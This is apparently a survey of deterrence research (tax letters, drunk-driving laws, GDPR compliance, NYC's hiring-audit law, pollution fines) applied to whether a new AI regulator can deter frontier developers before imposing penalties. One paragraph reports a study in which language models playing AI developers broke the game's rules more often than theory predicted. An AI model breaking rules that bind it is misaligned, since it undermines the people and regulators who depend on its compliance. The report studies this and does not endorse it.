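In *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field*, Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler (2009) separated the effect of a threat from the effect of any contact from the authorities. They worked with the agency that collects Austria's television and radio licence fee, which cost households between €206 and €263 a year in 2005. Evaders risked a home visit from inspectors and a fine of up to €2,180.

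The agency had a list of 50,498 people it suspected of not paying. A random 5% got no letter, and the rest got one of six letters. Three of the six explicitly threatened that an inspector would contact anyone who didn't reply, and that uncooperative people might face legal consequences and considerable costs. The agency kept its enforcement the same throughout, so the letters could change only what people believed and how easily they could register.

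Within 50 days, 7.7% of the people the agency had written to had registered to pay, compared with 0.8% of those who received no letter. The explicit threat accounted for little of this difference, raising registrations by about one percentage point, or 15%, over the agency's standard letter.

Part of the larger effect may have come from convenience, since the letters included a reply form and a postage-paid envelope. But Fellner and colleagues also showed the letters to a separate group, who thought detection was much more likely after reading one. Even people who got the standard letter learned that the agency had noticed them. The explicit threat also had no effect on people who faced no real risk of a sanction, which suggests that the others were responding to that risk and not just to a stern tone.

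Some letters appealed to fairness instead. They had no overall effect and reduced registrations in several subgroups. Fellner and colleagues had mentioned this possibility, quoting an earlier writer's warning that people may take a moral appeal as a sign that the enforcement system "must resort to rhetoric instead".

After 50 days, people with and without letters registered at about the same rate. The people most easily persuaded had presumably registered by then, but the letters had no further effect on the more than 90% who had not.

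The Austrian results suggest that, for AI regulators, contacting a particular company may matter more than making a general statement about legal powers. The AI Office's information requests to developers in August 2026 resemble the Austrian letters in that they went to particular companies, although a request for information doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

### Do firms respond to the odds or to the warning?

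In the standard theory of tax evasion, a firm should pay more tax if it learns that audits are more likely than it thought, and less if it learns they are less likely. Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, tested this with Uruguay's tax authority by sending letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms, which together paid more than $200 million in tax a year.

Bergolo and colleagues found that firms evaded less tax after receiving information about audits. Contrary to what the theory predicts, the firms responded to the warning itself and largely neglected the probability of being audited.

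A regulator can deter without an enforcement record. If AI developers behaved like these firms, an untested regulator could deter them by drawing attention to its powers, and the chance of punishment after detection, w, would hardly matter. But a frontier developer can pay lawyers to estimate the probability that the smaller firms neglected. It would also see the warning repeated for years, and one round of letters can't show whether firms stay afraid after repeated warnings with no penalty.

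Taxpayers in Denmark responded more to the odds of an audit. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* describes an experiment in which the authorities told different groups that their chance of an audit was zero, 50% or 100%. People reported more income when the stated chance was higher, though the gap between no audit and a certain one is large. Fellner and colleagues note that many of the Danish taxpayers nevertheless reported lower taxable incomes, as Minnesota's high earners had.

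In the Danish study, income that taxpayers reported themselves was only about 5% of their total income but accounted for 87% of the evasion that auditors detected. AI laws rely heavily on developers' own reports, so regulators most need the kind of information that Danish taxpayers were most likely to misstate.

### What offenders learn from arrests and from escaping them

Offenders learn about risk from experience as well as from letters. Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, estimated how much an arrest changes an offender's belief about the chance of getting caught. They used data from a study that followed 1,354 young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years and repeatedly asked them about their crimes and the risks they thought they ran.

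An arrest after a single crime raised an offender's perceived risk by 6.3% compared with no arrest, so someone who would otherwise have put the risk at 40% would put it at about 42.5%. This change is much smaller than the one in the previous section's invented example, where one fine raised a developer's estimate of w from 0.26 to 0.65.

Experience probably explains part of the difference. Anwar and Loughran found that more experienced offenders reacted less to an arrest, which makes sense because they already had plenty of evidence about their chances of arrest. Developers have almost no evidence about an untested regulator, so they should learn more from its first penalty than these offenders learned from one arrest, though the study can't show how much more.

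Offenders also learned from crimes that went undetected. Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015) report in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, a US Justice Department bulletin on the same offenders, that perceived risk fell when a crime had no legal consequences. If developers learn similarly, a regulator loses credibility with a developer each time the developer knowingly breaks a rule and hears nothing, even if the regulator never knew of the violation. Keeping the regulator's decisions private wouldn't prevent this.

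Anwar and Loughran found that being arrested for an aggressive crime raised people's perceived risk of arrest for crimes such as theft too, though perhaps slightly less than for aggressive crimes. By analogy, a regulator that fined developers for late paperwork would also make its threats over serious safety failures more credible, though perhaps less so than its threats over paperwork.

Loughran and colleagues describe a threshold at about 30%, below which offending did not vary with perceived risk. Between 30% and 90%, offending fell steadily as perceived risk rose, and above 90% it fell faster. Before the regulator had acted, the developer in the previous section's example put its overall chance of a fine at 0.3 × 0.26, or about 8%. One fine raised that to about 20%. Both estimates are below 30%, so if companies had the same threshold as these young offenders, the fine would have changed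 the developer's beliefs but not its conduct.

There is no particular reason to expect a company to share that threshold, and offenders weren't randomly assigned to think the risk was high. Some of the same evidence suggests that being untested may help a regulator deter. For crimes that bring in money, perceived risk at the low end of the scale deterred offenders more strongly when they were unsure of their estimates. People often prefer a known risk to an unknown one, and nobody knows the odds of punishment under a law that no regulator has enforced.

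A poor first inspection might remove this advantage. In a laboratory experiment, reported in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm varied the share of undeclared income that an audit uncovered. Audits increased later compliance when they found most of this income and reduced it when they missed most of it. An AI regulator that examines a model without the skill to find its faults could have less influence over the developer than if it had not examined the model at all.

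### Certainty against severity

In Becker's theory, a risk-neutral company gives equal weight to the certainty and the severity of punishment. Researchers have long disputed which has more effect in practice, and their findings tend to vary with the setting they study.

*Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen, 2012) reports laboratory experiments in which raising the severity of punishment deterred people more than an equivalent increase in its probability. Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021) point out that other laboratory results are mixed. Studies of actual crime more often find that certainty matters most.

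Becker's model implies one possible explanation, that offenders like taking risks. Engel and Nagin (2015), in *Who is Afraid of the Stick?*, tested this in an experiment that ruled out two rival explanations, impatience and the stigma of punishment. Severity deterred risk-averse participants more than certainty did, as the theory predicts. But certainty didn't deter risk-seeking participants more than severity did when the offence paid off or broke even on average, so a taste for risk can't be the whole explanation.

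Credibility may explain much of the rest. In a typical laboratory experiment, the experimenter announces the chance of a penalty and then applies it, so participants can believe the threat. Outside the laboratory, people may know the maximum sentence and still doubt that anyone will impose it. Paternoster and Iovanni discuss the criminologists Grasmick and Bryjak's hypothesis that severity deters only when punishment is certain enough for the threat to be credible. On this view, laboratory experiments measure the effect of a larger fine on people who already believe it will be imposed, while field studies also include people who don't.

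Earnhart and Friesen (2014) found a similar pattern among companies. They examined wastewater from 508 large American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001. They measured the certainty of punishment by counting the sanctions that federal authorities had recently imposed on a plant or on similar plants in the same state, and its severity by the average size of those sanctions. Where enforcement was strong, increasing either one reduced pollution, and certainty was more effective than severity. Each had a greater effect when the other was high.

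Where enforcement was weak, an increase in either was associated with more pollution. Earnhart and Friesen argue that some managers comply because they want to obey the law or cooperate with regulators, and that a small threat can weaken this motive without creating enough fear to replace it.

The finding is relevant to a new AI regulator, which has to begin with weak enforcement, but it isn't strong evidence that a first small fine would backfire. The authorities didn't impose sanctions at random. The average plant also discharged only 32% of what its permit allowed, so much of the extra pollution may have been legal.

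In the study, larger sanctions did less good where sanctions were rare, so legislators may not be able to make up for an untested regulator by raising the maximum fine.

### Simulated races between AI developers

Researchers can't randomly assign frontier developers to face a threatened penalty, so some use simulations instead. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which governments license private regulators and every AI company must use one. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, which is a modest step toward such a market.

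The model has 50 companies and 50 regulators, which tend to copy whichever strategies have worked best. Companies meet in pairs and race to build a new AI system. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but exposes it to a disaster that wipes out its winnings. A regulator can invest in good tests, which give it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, or save the money and catch none. Companies see what the regulator has chosen before they decide how to behave. An unsafe company that gets caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

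In one of the paper's main examples, an unsafe company is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and has a 60% chance of disaster. Suppose winning at the safe speed is worth 100 per period. Two safe companies have equal chances of winning, so each expects 50 minus 1 for the cost of safety work, or 49. If nobody is watching, an unsafe company beats a safe rival and collects the prize 1.5 times as fast, so it earns 150 if it avoids disaster. With a 40% chance of avoiding it, the company expects 60, which is more than the 49 it would expect if it were safe too.

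With a 60% chance of detection, the unsafe company expects only 44, because it has just a one-in-three chance of winning once it has been slowed, so safe development is the better choice. Bova and colleagues found that a detection rate of about 60% brought companies' behaviour closest to what was best for society in their model. Lower rates left too many companies unsafe, and higher rates made companies cautious even where society would have gained from faster development.

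The paper mainly examines how a government could get regulators to invest in good tests, and it compares two ways of paying them. A "bounty" rewards a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that misses an unsafe company. The table gives a regulator's profit under each scheme when good tests cost 1 and the payment is 1.2.

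| Payment scheme and regulator's choice | Companies always safe | Companies always unsafe | Companies safe only if the regulator has good tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, good tests | −1 | −0.28 | −1 |
| Bounty, no tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vigilant, good tests | 0.2 | −0.57 | 0.2 |
| Vigilant, no tests | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column matters most because companies that can see how closely a regulator is watching will adjust to it. Under the bounty, good tests deter these companies so well that the regulator catches nobody and loses its investment. It then stops testing, and the companies become unsafe again. The vigilant incentive rewards regulators for deterrence even when there is nobody to catch, so many keep investing. Some still become complacent once companies are reliably safe, because a regulator would then earn 1.2 without testing.

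A legislature that judged an AI regulator by the number of fines it imposed would be offering it something like a bounty for each fine, and might cut the budget of an agency that imposed few fines because its threats were working.

The model is less informative about bluffing. Its regulators can fail to notice an unsafe company, but they always act against those they catch, so in the expected-penalty formula d varies between zero and 0.6 while w is always 1. Bova and colleagues' payoffs imply that with a lower w, the company racing against a safe rival in the example above would do better to cut corners if regulators slowed fewer than about 69% of the unsafe companies they caught. A company in that position that expected such leniency would not be deterred, even by a regulator with excellent tests.

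Bova and colleagues doubted one threat, a punishment that barred unsafe companies from development altogether. They thought it implausible in practice because history suggests that governments struggle to exclude companies from markets where they have a strong foothold. They cited Microsoft, which faced legal action over anti-competitive behaviour and still operates in the same markets. This gives developers another reason to doubt that the EU would order a widely used model off the market.

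*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators who may not carry out their threats because enforcement is too costly. In its game, users decide whether to trust AI systems, and developers decide whether to build safe ones. Safe development emerged only when regulators had an incentive to enforce the rules. Governments could provide that incentive by rewarding effective regulators. Users could also provide it by trusting AI systems only when regulators did their job, if enforcement wasn't too expensive. The second mechanism requires users to tell effective regulators from ineffective ones, which is difficult before a regulator has a track record.

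Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Trust AI Regulation?*, gave these three roles to language models. The models trusted less and broke the rules more than the mathematical theory predicted, and the results varied with the language model used. That variation is a good reason not to treat the results as forecasts of what executives would do. A language model playing a developer has no shareholders or legal department, and its choices may reflect how people write about such games more than how companies behave in them.

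### From thousands of taxpayers to a few developers

Before the Minnesota experiment, a statistician calculated that the department would need to warn roughly 1,600 taxpayers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% rise in tax. There are far too few frontier developers for an experiment on that scale. A regulator also couldn't keep a control group unaware of the threat, because every large developer already knows what the laws say.

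The Austrian letters worked mostly by alerting people that the authorities had noticed them. Frontier developers don't need this alert, since they employ people to follow regulators and many lobbied over the laws in question. Adding an explicit threat had a smaller effect, about one percentage point, which may be a better guide to what a warning can achieve with a company that is already paying attention.

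The authorities in these letter experiments also had a record of enforcement. The Austrian agency's inspectors had a clearance rate of one third in 2004, and people generally know that tax offices carry out audits. The experiments therefore show that people respond to a threat from an authority known to punish, but they do not test how people would respond to the same letter from an authority that had never punished anyone.

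Few of the people who got these letters could do much about the authority that sent them. A household that owes €206 won't spend years fighting the licence-fee agency in court or persuade parliament to change the fee. A frontier developer can try both long litigation and lobbying, but none of the experiments gave participants a way to weaken the regulator instead of obeying it.

Simulations can include a small number of powerful companies, but only by assuming how they make decisions. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large AI companies may plan further ahead and copy their rivals less than the companies in their model. Such a company might comply earlier because it foresees the regulator's first case, or it might work out sooner that the regulator is bluffing.

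## Natural cases: compliance with new laws before the first penalty

Under a new law, people sometimes have to judge a threat before they have seen anyone carry it out, a situation the letter experiments could not create. When penalties come late or rarely, researchers can follow compliance from the day a law takes effect and see whether it lasts. But nobody assigns new laws to countries or companies at random. A new law usually comes with publicity, legal advice and pressure from customers, and any of these could change behaviour even if nobody feared a penalty.

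### Britain's breath tests

On 9 October 1967 it became an offence in Britain to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. Under the Road Safety Act, police could demand a breath test from drivers who had an accident, committed a moving traffic offence or gave an officer reason to suspect drinking. *Deterrence of the Drinking Driver* (Ross, 1981) traces what happened after the law took effect.

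The Act made drunk drivers easier to detect and convict but didn't increase the penalty, so it raised d and w in the expected-penalty formula but not F. Drivers most feared losing their licence for a year, and Parliament had already made that mandatory in 1962. But under the earlier law, prosecutors had to prove that alcohol had impaired the driver, and sympathetic juries often acquitted.

Ross found that deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights, adjusted for the usual seasonal variation, fell by 66% between September and October 1967. In weekday commuting hours, when few drivers have been drinking, the fall was small enough to be due to chance. People still drove about as much at night. The transport minister, Barbara Castle, told Parliament that she estimated car traffic in November was 1% higher than a year earlier between 10 p.m. and midnight, and 1% lower between midnight and 4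 a.m. (Hansard, 1968). Alcohol sales didn't change, but the share of pub drinkers who said they went home by car fell from 49% to 37%.

Drivers responded this way even though the police tested few of them. The police prosecuted drivers from the start, so the period before the first penalty was short, but they gave so few breath tests that hundreds of thousands of testing devices expired and the government threw them away. In 1970 they gave about 70,000 tests, while Swedish police gave 48,000 in a country with less than a sixth of Britain's population.

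Ross calculated that British police gave about one test for every two million vehicle miles. Someone who drove five miles home from the pub twice a week would cover 520 miles a year and, at that average rate, could expect one test in about 3,800 years. Police chose drivers they had some reason to stop, so a drunk driver's risk was higher. But even at 50 times the average rate, that driver could expect one test in about 77 years.

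The effect wore off, as the share of fatally injured drivers who were over the legal limit shows.

| 1967 (to September) | 1968 | 1969 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 20% | 25% | 23% | 27% | 30% | 33% | 36% | 38% | 38% |

Some of the benefit lasted longer when measured by the share of road deaths that happened between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. That share fell from 28.3% in the year before the Act to 21.3% in the first year, and had risen to only 26.2% by 1972–73. The effect on less serious accidents may have faded sooner. The Scottish secretary told Parliament that night-time deaths had fallen by about 28% in the first year, but the reduction in other night-time casualties had not lasted into the later months (Hansard, 1969).

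Ross thought that publicity had made drivers greatly overestimate their chance of getting caught, and that they gradually learned the truth from experience. He had no direct evidence of how their beliefs changed. He also considered whether people were simply drinking more, and answered that they could still have kept their drinking separate from their driving. Heavier drinking could still have contributed, though. If drivers' loss of fear were the only cause, the share over the limit should have returned to about 32%, but it reached 38%, so something else was probably raising it as well.

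### Fear or publicity?

The government spent £350,000 publicising the Act. Bennett and Westwick, in *Report on a study of Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967*, recorded the opinion that this campaign might have caused part of the fall in accidents. Advertising can deter drunk driving by making people more afraid of the police, but it can also work without deterrence by persuading them that drunk driving is dangerous.

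Ross's evidence from other countries suggests that publicity mattered a great deal, however it worked. Norway introduced a similar law in 1936, and the country's two leading motoring journals didn't mention it that year or the next. Ross found no change in road deaths when the law took effect. This is weak evidence, because Norway had few cars and already imprisoned drunk drivers.

New Zealand is a better comparison because its 1969 law closely followed Britain's. In the first full year, the authorities prosecuted drivers at about three times the British rate per vehicle. Yet Paul Hurst, who evaluated the law, found no immediate effect like Britain's and attributed the difference mostly to publicity. Ross read the same figures as showing a small effect that faded. On either reading, New Zealand's law had less initial effect than Britain's despite more active enforcement.

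Judges acquitted some drivers under the British law on technicalities, such as that the officer had no test kit with him when he stopped the suspect. The acquittals kept the law in the news, and Ross thought it very likely that this attention helped to sustain drivers' fear. In the models described earlier, each acquittal should instead have made the threat less credible.

In 1975 the chief constable of Cheshire, an English county, ordered his officers to breath-test every driver involved in a night-time crash or traffic violation. During one week in July they gave 284 tests, compared with 31 in the same period a year earlier. He hadn't publicised the order, and serious crashes did not fall that month. He repeated the exercise for most of September. This time word got out, motoring organisations and local politicians protested, and serious crashes fell by more than chance would explain. The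 July trial was too short for a fair comparison, but the results make sense, since testing that nobody hears about can deter only the drivers who are tested.

A stricter rule may achieve little if people don't expect the police to enforce it. After Scotland lowered its alcohol limit, researchers found no large improvement in road safety. The University of Bath's *Stricter drink-drive limits, enforcement and high-risk offenders* gives enforcement as one reason. Another is that taxis and buses were no cheaper or easier to find than before.

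### Why crackdowns wear off

Police crackdowns are sudden increases in patrols, arrests or threats of arrest. Of 18 crackdowns examined in case studies, 15 deterred offenders at first, but only two of those had long-term effects. In most long crackdowns the effect soon began to shrink, sometimes even though the police stayed or punished more people than before.

Ross's explanation doesn't fully cover those cases. If offenders were only learning that the police rarely punished anyone, they shouldn't have become bolder while punishment was increasing. Perhaps they had at first expected even more punishment than there was. They may also have learned where the police went and how to avoid them, as an AI developer might learn which documents inspectors ask for and which tests they run.

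In all five case studies with later data, crackdowns continued to deter people after they ended, and in two of them the effect lasted longer than the crackdown had. Police might do better with short crackdowns that move from one target to another, because people would still be cautious after the officers had left.

*Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* (2012) examined whether deterrence fades during a crackdown and whether any remains afterwards, a distinction drawn by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman. In Philadelphia, the effect of foot patrols declined over 22 weeks but not over 12. The experiment therefore supports short campaigns, but none of the patrols had a lasting effect after the officers left.

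### What websites did when the GDPR took effect

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is closer to the AI Act than driving laws are. Drivers are individuals, and most of them risked a fixed penalty, while the GDPR applies to companies, including foreign ones that serve Europeans, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. The EU adopted it in April 2016, but regulators could not enforce it until 25 May 2018.

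Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites between May and December 2018. They counted each site's technology vendors, the outside companies that supply services such as advertising and audience measurement. Vendors often handle visitors' personal data, so a website can reduce its legal risk by dropping some of them.

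The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the deadline and 12.4 a week later, a drop of about one in seven. Three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, although websites had two years to prepare. By the end of the year the average had returned to its old level, but the use of some kinds of vendor had not.

| Type of vendor | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|
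| All vendors | −14% | 0% |
| Advertising | −24% | −6% |
| Audience measurement | −11% | −2% |
| Social media | −12% | −3% |
| Hosting | −10% | +5% |
| Privacy compliance | +23% | +124% |

Johnson and colleagues had no control group, because the GDPR also influenced the way many foreign websites treated European visitors. The sudden fall at the deadline is still hard to explain without the law, but the slower recovery has several possible causes.

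Fear of fines probably contributed to the fall. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites whose visitors were mostly European. If sites had been responding to their visitors' wishes, the mostly European ones should have changed more. Fines depend on worldwide revenue, so an American newspaper with a few European readers risked a large penalty for very little European income. Johnson and colleagues present this explanation as speculation, but it follows from Becker's condition when G is small and F is large.

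Websites didn't return to the old average simply by undoing their cuts, so the recovery may not reflect a loss of fear. Only 32% of the vendor relationships they cut in the first week had resumed by the end of the year. Most of the increase came from vendors that the sites had not been using before the deadline. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6% a year, which could account for roughly a fifth of the recovery. New tools for obtaining visitors' consent explain less than 2% of it.

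Weak enforcement may explain some of the rest. Regulators imposed few fines of any kind in 2018, and 21 of 30 national data protection authorities later told the EU's central privacy body that they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have felt less pressure as the months passed, but couldn't measure what websites expected.

Early compliance was also incomplete. Most websites that asked for consent assumed visitors agreed unless they opted out, and sites commonly loaded vendors' tracking cookies before visitors had answered. Dutch and Irish regulators publicly criticised this practice, but it was still widespread in 2019. While regulators were issuing reports instead of fines, the industry settled on its own interpretation of the law.

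If a regulator waits too long, a violation may therefore be normal practice by the time it brings its first case, and any company it picks can say that its competitors do the same. Johnson and colleagues thought regulators would prefer to pursue websites that broke both the law and the industry's norms, so a violation would become safer as it became more common. Frontier developers are few enough that they can quickly settle on shared norms, such as how much detail a published safety framework needs.

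The first penalties on websites for their use of cookies came in December 2020, two and a half years after the deadline, when the French regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. It had also given websites until 1 April 2021 to obtain explicit consent before loading cookies. The average number of vendors fell by about 3.6% in the four weeks around that date, but by then websites were responding to a regulator that had already imposed fines.

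A bigger fall, of 7.1%, came between August and October 2020, before either fine. An industry association, IAB Europe, was replacing its technical standard for passing visitors' choices on to vendors, and every website that adopted the new version had to review its vendors one by one. Fear of regulators may have been one reason for the new standard, but the immediate cause of the fall at individual websites was the required review. The requirement in the American AI laws to write and publish a safety framework might similarly prompt a company to review its safety practices, even if it expects no fine.

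### A law that few employers visibly obeyed

New York City's Local Law 144 didn't produce even a temporary rush to comply. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

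For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

Nobody can tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties because they describe their hiring processes differently. An employer with no published audit might have no such tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have put the audit where nobody could find it. Investigators can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, and the study's title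 refers to this uncertainty.

The threat was also weak. The law gave the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection no power to look for violations, so it had to rely on complaints. Job applicants couldn't sue under the law and usually couldn't tell whether software had rejected them. The researchers knew of no complaints when the study appeared.

For some employers, obeying may have been riskier than not obeying. American regulators often see a warning sign of discrimination when one group's selection rate is below four fifths of another's. Publishing an audit with such a result would give evidence to anyone who wanted to bring a discrimination case. That case could cost the employer far more than violating Local Law 144, which *Null Compliance* calculates could cost at most $547,500 a year. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above four fifths. Employers with worse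 results may have kept them private, although the same pattern would appear if most of the tools met the standard. AI developers could face a similar choice if describing a model's dangers in a required document would help someone sue them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's complaint handling and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. A technology vendor's guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city found one problem in a review of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The city had received two complaints in two years.

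If the one problem the city found was among those 17, the city detected about 6% of the violations at the companies it examined. An employer facing the maximum yearly penalty of $547,500 would then have an expected penalty of about $32,000, even if the city punished every violation it detected. The expected penalty was lower for employers the city never examined.

The criticism may have made the threat more credible than enforcement had. DLA Piper told employers that the city might now take a stricter approach. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026), also lawyers, listed the audit among three developments employers should know about. Employers may reasonably expect an agency to act after a public embarrassment, at least for a while.

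The AI laws partly avoid the problem of scope. A large developer can't easily escape SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue by describing its operations differently. But deciding whether an event counts as a "critical safety incident" takes much more judgment. Like the students who found no audit, outsiders who see no incident report can't tell whether the developer broke the law or had nothing it was required to report.

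### Raising the maximum fine

In a 2002 study of hazardous waste, the economist Sarah Stafford examined what happened when the maximum penalty rose under existing rules. Shimshack and Ward report that violations fell after the increase. This suggests that companies may respond to a higher maximum penalty before a regulator imposes it.

Stafford compared the number of violations before and after the change and had no data on actual enforcement or penalties. Her comparison therefore can't separate the effect of fear of larger fines from that of any change in enforcement at about the same time. The change also raised only the maximum fine under an existing law, so companies could combine the new figure with what they already knew about their chances of punishment.

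By contrast, Durlauf and Nagin found little evidence that harsher punishment strongly deters ordinary crime. Companies may respond differently because they employ people to notice when a maximum fine goes up. The companies Stafford studied may also have faced enforcement strong enough for a larger fine to matter, as it did at the chemical plants Earnhart and Friesen studied.

### Where early compliance lasted

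Drivers in Britain and website operators in Europe changed their behaviour abruptly on a widely known date. Employers in New York also had a deadline, but they could avoid the duty by interpreting it narrowly, and nobody was likely to challenge them. A new threat seems to work best at first when it is well publicised and people can tell that the rule applies to them, and both conditions can be met before a regulator has punished anyone.

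Whether compliance lasted depended partly on how easily people could return to their old habits. A British driver could do so on any evening. A website that had replaced one vendor with another had less reason to switch back, which may be why two thirds of the broken relationships stayed broken. Similarly, a developer that has already hired safety staff and built an incident-reporting system saves only the running costs by abandoning them. But the websites' overall use of vendors recovered, and a developer could likewise keep its staff and published framework while gradually giving the staff less to do and applying the framework less strictly.

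Continued attention from regulators may also have helped. European regulators had criticised advertising vendors more than any other type, and websites were still using 6% fewer of them at the end of 2018, before anyone in the industry had paid a fine. However, the use of advertising vendors had also fallen the most at first, so it needed the largest rise to return to its earlier level.

Compliance also depends on how quickly people learn whether a law is enforced. A regular drinker could test the British law every weekend and discover within months that nothing happened. A frontier developer releases far fewer models, and its competitors would not see many of its violations, so its fear of an untested regulator might fade more slowly than a driver's. But some AI duties are continuous, and a company that quietly stops following part of its own framework gets new evidence every day that nobody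 has noticed.

In both Britain and the EU, compliance was highest soon after enforcement began. In Britain, the share of drivers killed who were over the alcohol limit was lowest in 1968, the first full year of enforcement, and in the EU, websites used the fewest vendors one week after the deadline. Good behaviour by AI developers in the European Commission's first few months of enforcement therefore would not show whether they will keep believing the threat or stop within a year.

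## Field studies: what one fine does to other firms under the same regulator

Firms that see no penalties for a year or two may stop worrying about a new law, so a regulator eventually has to punish someone to keep its threat credible. Economists have tried to measure how much one penalty changes the behaviour of firms that didn't receive it. The most detailed evidence comes from studies of water pollution in the United States, where large factories must report their discharges every month whether or not an inspector has visited. Researchers can therefore count the violations that regulators left unpunished, which is rarely possible under other laws.

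### Fines on pulp and paper mills

Shimshack and Ward studied 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills using data from 1988 to 1996. The mills fell under 23 regulatory jurisdictions, 15 run by state agencies and eight by regional offices of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each mill's permit limited its discharges of suspended solids and of organic matter, which uses up the oxygen in a river as it decays.

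Mills met their limits in most months, but 99 of them exceeded a limit at least once, and the data contain 423 violations. Regulators imposed 24 fines, about one for every 18 violations, and 15 of the 23 authorities imposed none for these pollutants. The average fine was $48,000 and the smallest was $500.

Shimshack and Ward wanted to separate a fine's effect on the mill that paid it from its effect on every mill under the same regulator. Their model estimates the chance that a mill exceeds a limit in a given month. In simplified form:

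chance of a violation = Φ(a × A + b × B + other factors)

A is 1 if the regulator fined any mill in the jurisdiction during the previous 12 months, and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if it fined this mill. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability. A fined mill scores 1 on both variables, so *a* measures the effect common to all mills and *b* any extra effect on the fined mill. Similar variables cover fines from 13 to 24 months earlier. The other factors include inspections, the mill's size, paper prices and the season.

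The estimate of *a* was −0.51, far too large to be due to chance, while *b* was −0.07 and indistinguishable from zero. Shimshack and Ward then used these coefficients to predict each state's violations with and without each fine. On average, a fine reduced the chance of a violation across the state by about 64% in the following year, and the reduction ranged from 31% to 75% between states. Including the extra effect on the fined mill raised the average only to about 67%.

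Other mills therefore improved almost as much as the fined mill. But regulators fined so few mills that the estimate of *b* is imprecise, and the data can't rule out a substantial extra effect on the fined mills.

In the second year the reduction shrank to about 27%, and that estimate could be due to chance. The decline fits Shimshack and Ward's view that factories give more weight to recent events. The average jurisdiction had only about nine mills and two violations a year, so one fine would have prevented roughly 1.3 violations in the first year and half a violation in the second.

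Regulators also issued 44 formal orders and notices of non-compliance that carried no fine. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from these on the mills that received them or on other mills. The estimate for all mills is precise enough to rule out an effect close to that of a fine. An additional inspection reduced violations at the inspected mill over the next year, but by much less than a fine did.

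In another version of the model, a 10% larger fine was associated with about 1% fewer violations. This is weak evidence that the size of a fine matters, because most of the variation in that version is between years with a fine and years without one.

### Could something else explain the result?

The mills reported their own violations, so a manager alarmed by a neighbour's fine might start under-reporting discharges instead of reducing them, which would look like deterrence in the data. Shimshack and Ward thought this unlikely because employees could go to prison for deliberate misreporting, whereas the company paid the fine for an ordinary violation.

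Shimshack and Ward also compared months when an inspector was present with months without an inspection. If mills normally under-reported their discharges, their reported compliance should have looked worse during inspections. It didn't differ significantly, even in the year after a fine. Shimshack and Ward acknowledged that a mill could have defeated this test by cutting its discharges during the visit. Also, only about 40% of inspections involved any sampling.

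Regulators tended to inspect mills they suspected of violations, so in a simple regression inspections appeared to cause violations. Shimshack and Ward corrected for this by accounting for how often regulators inspected each mill over the whole period, and by predicting inspections at one mill from how often the same regulator had visited other mills that month. The second step separates changes in the agency's overall activity from its suspicions about a particular mill. With both corrections, they found that inspections reduced violations.

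They made no equivalent correction for the timing of fines. A regulator fines a mill after a bad spell, and the mill might have improved anyway. Such a recovery probably explains little of the result, because unexplained changes in a mill's violations died out within about three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation. A fined mill's recovery is also unlikely to explain improvement at neighbouring mills.

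A general crackdown is harder to rule out. A new agency head might fine one mill and also tell staff to press all the others about their permits. The others would improve because of that pressure, even if they had never heard of the fine. Before any statistical adjustment, violation rates were 62% lower in years after a fine than in other years. The result therefore doesn't depend on a complicated model, but a crackdown would produce the same pattern. With only 24 fines from eight authorities, a few crackdowns could have noticeably raised the average effect.

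### How news of a penalty spreads

*Enforcement Spillovers* (Rincke and Traxler, 2011) examined how news of enforcement spreads among Austrian households that owed the television licence fee, the same fee used in the letter experiment described earlier. Inspectors visited suspected evaders without uniforms or marked cars, and nobody announced where they would go next, so other households could learn of a visit mainly by talking to someone who had been visited.

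Inspectors earned €20 for each household they registered and paid their own travel costs. They chose which towns to visit and would prefer those with many evaders, so comparing towns directly would be misleading. Rincke and Traxler instead used snowfall, which changed the number of inspections for reasons unrelated to residents' honesty. During the exceptionally snowy winter of 2005–06, inspectors avoided mountain roads and worked at lower altitudes.

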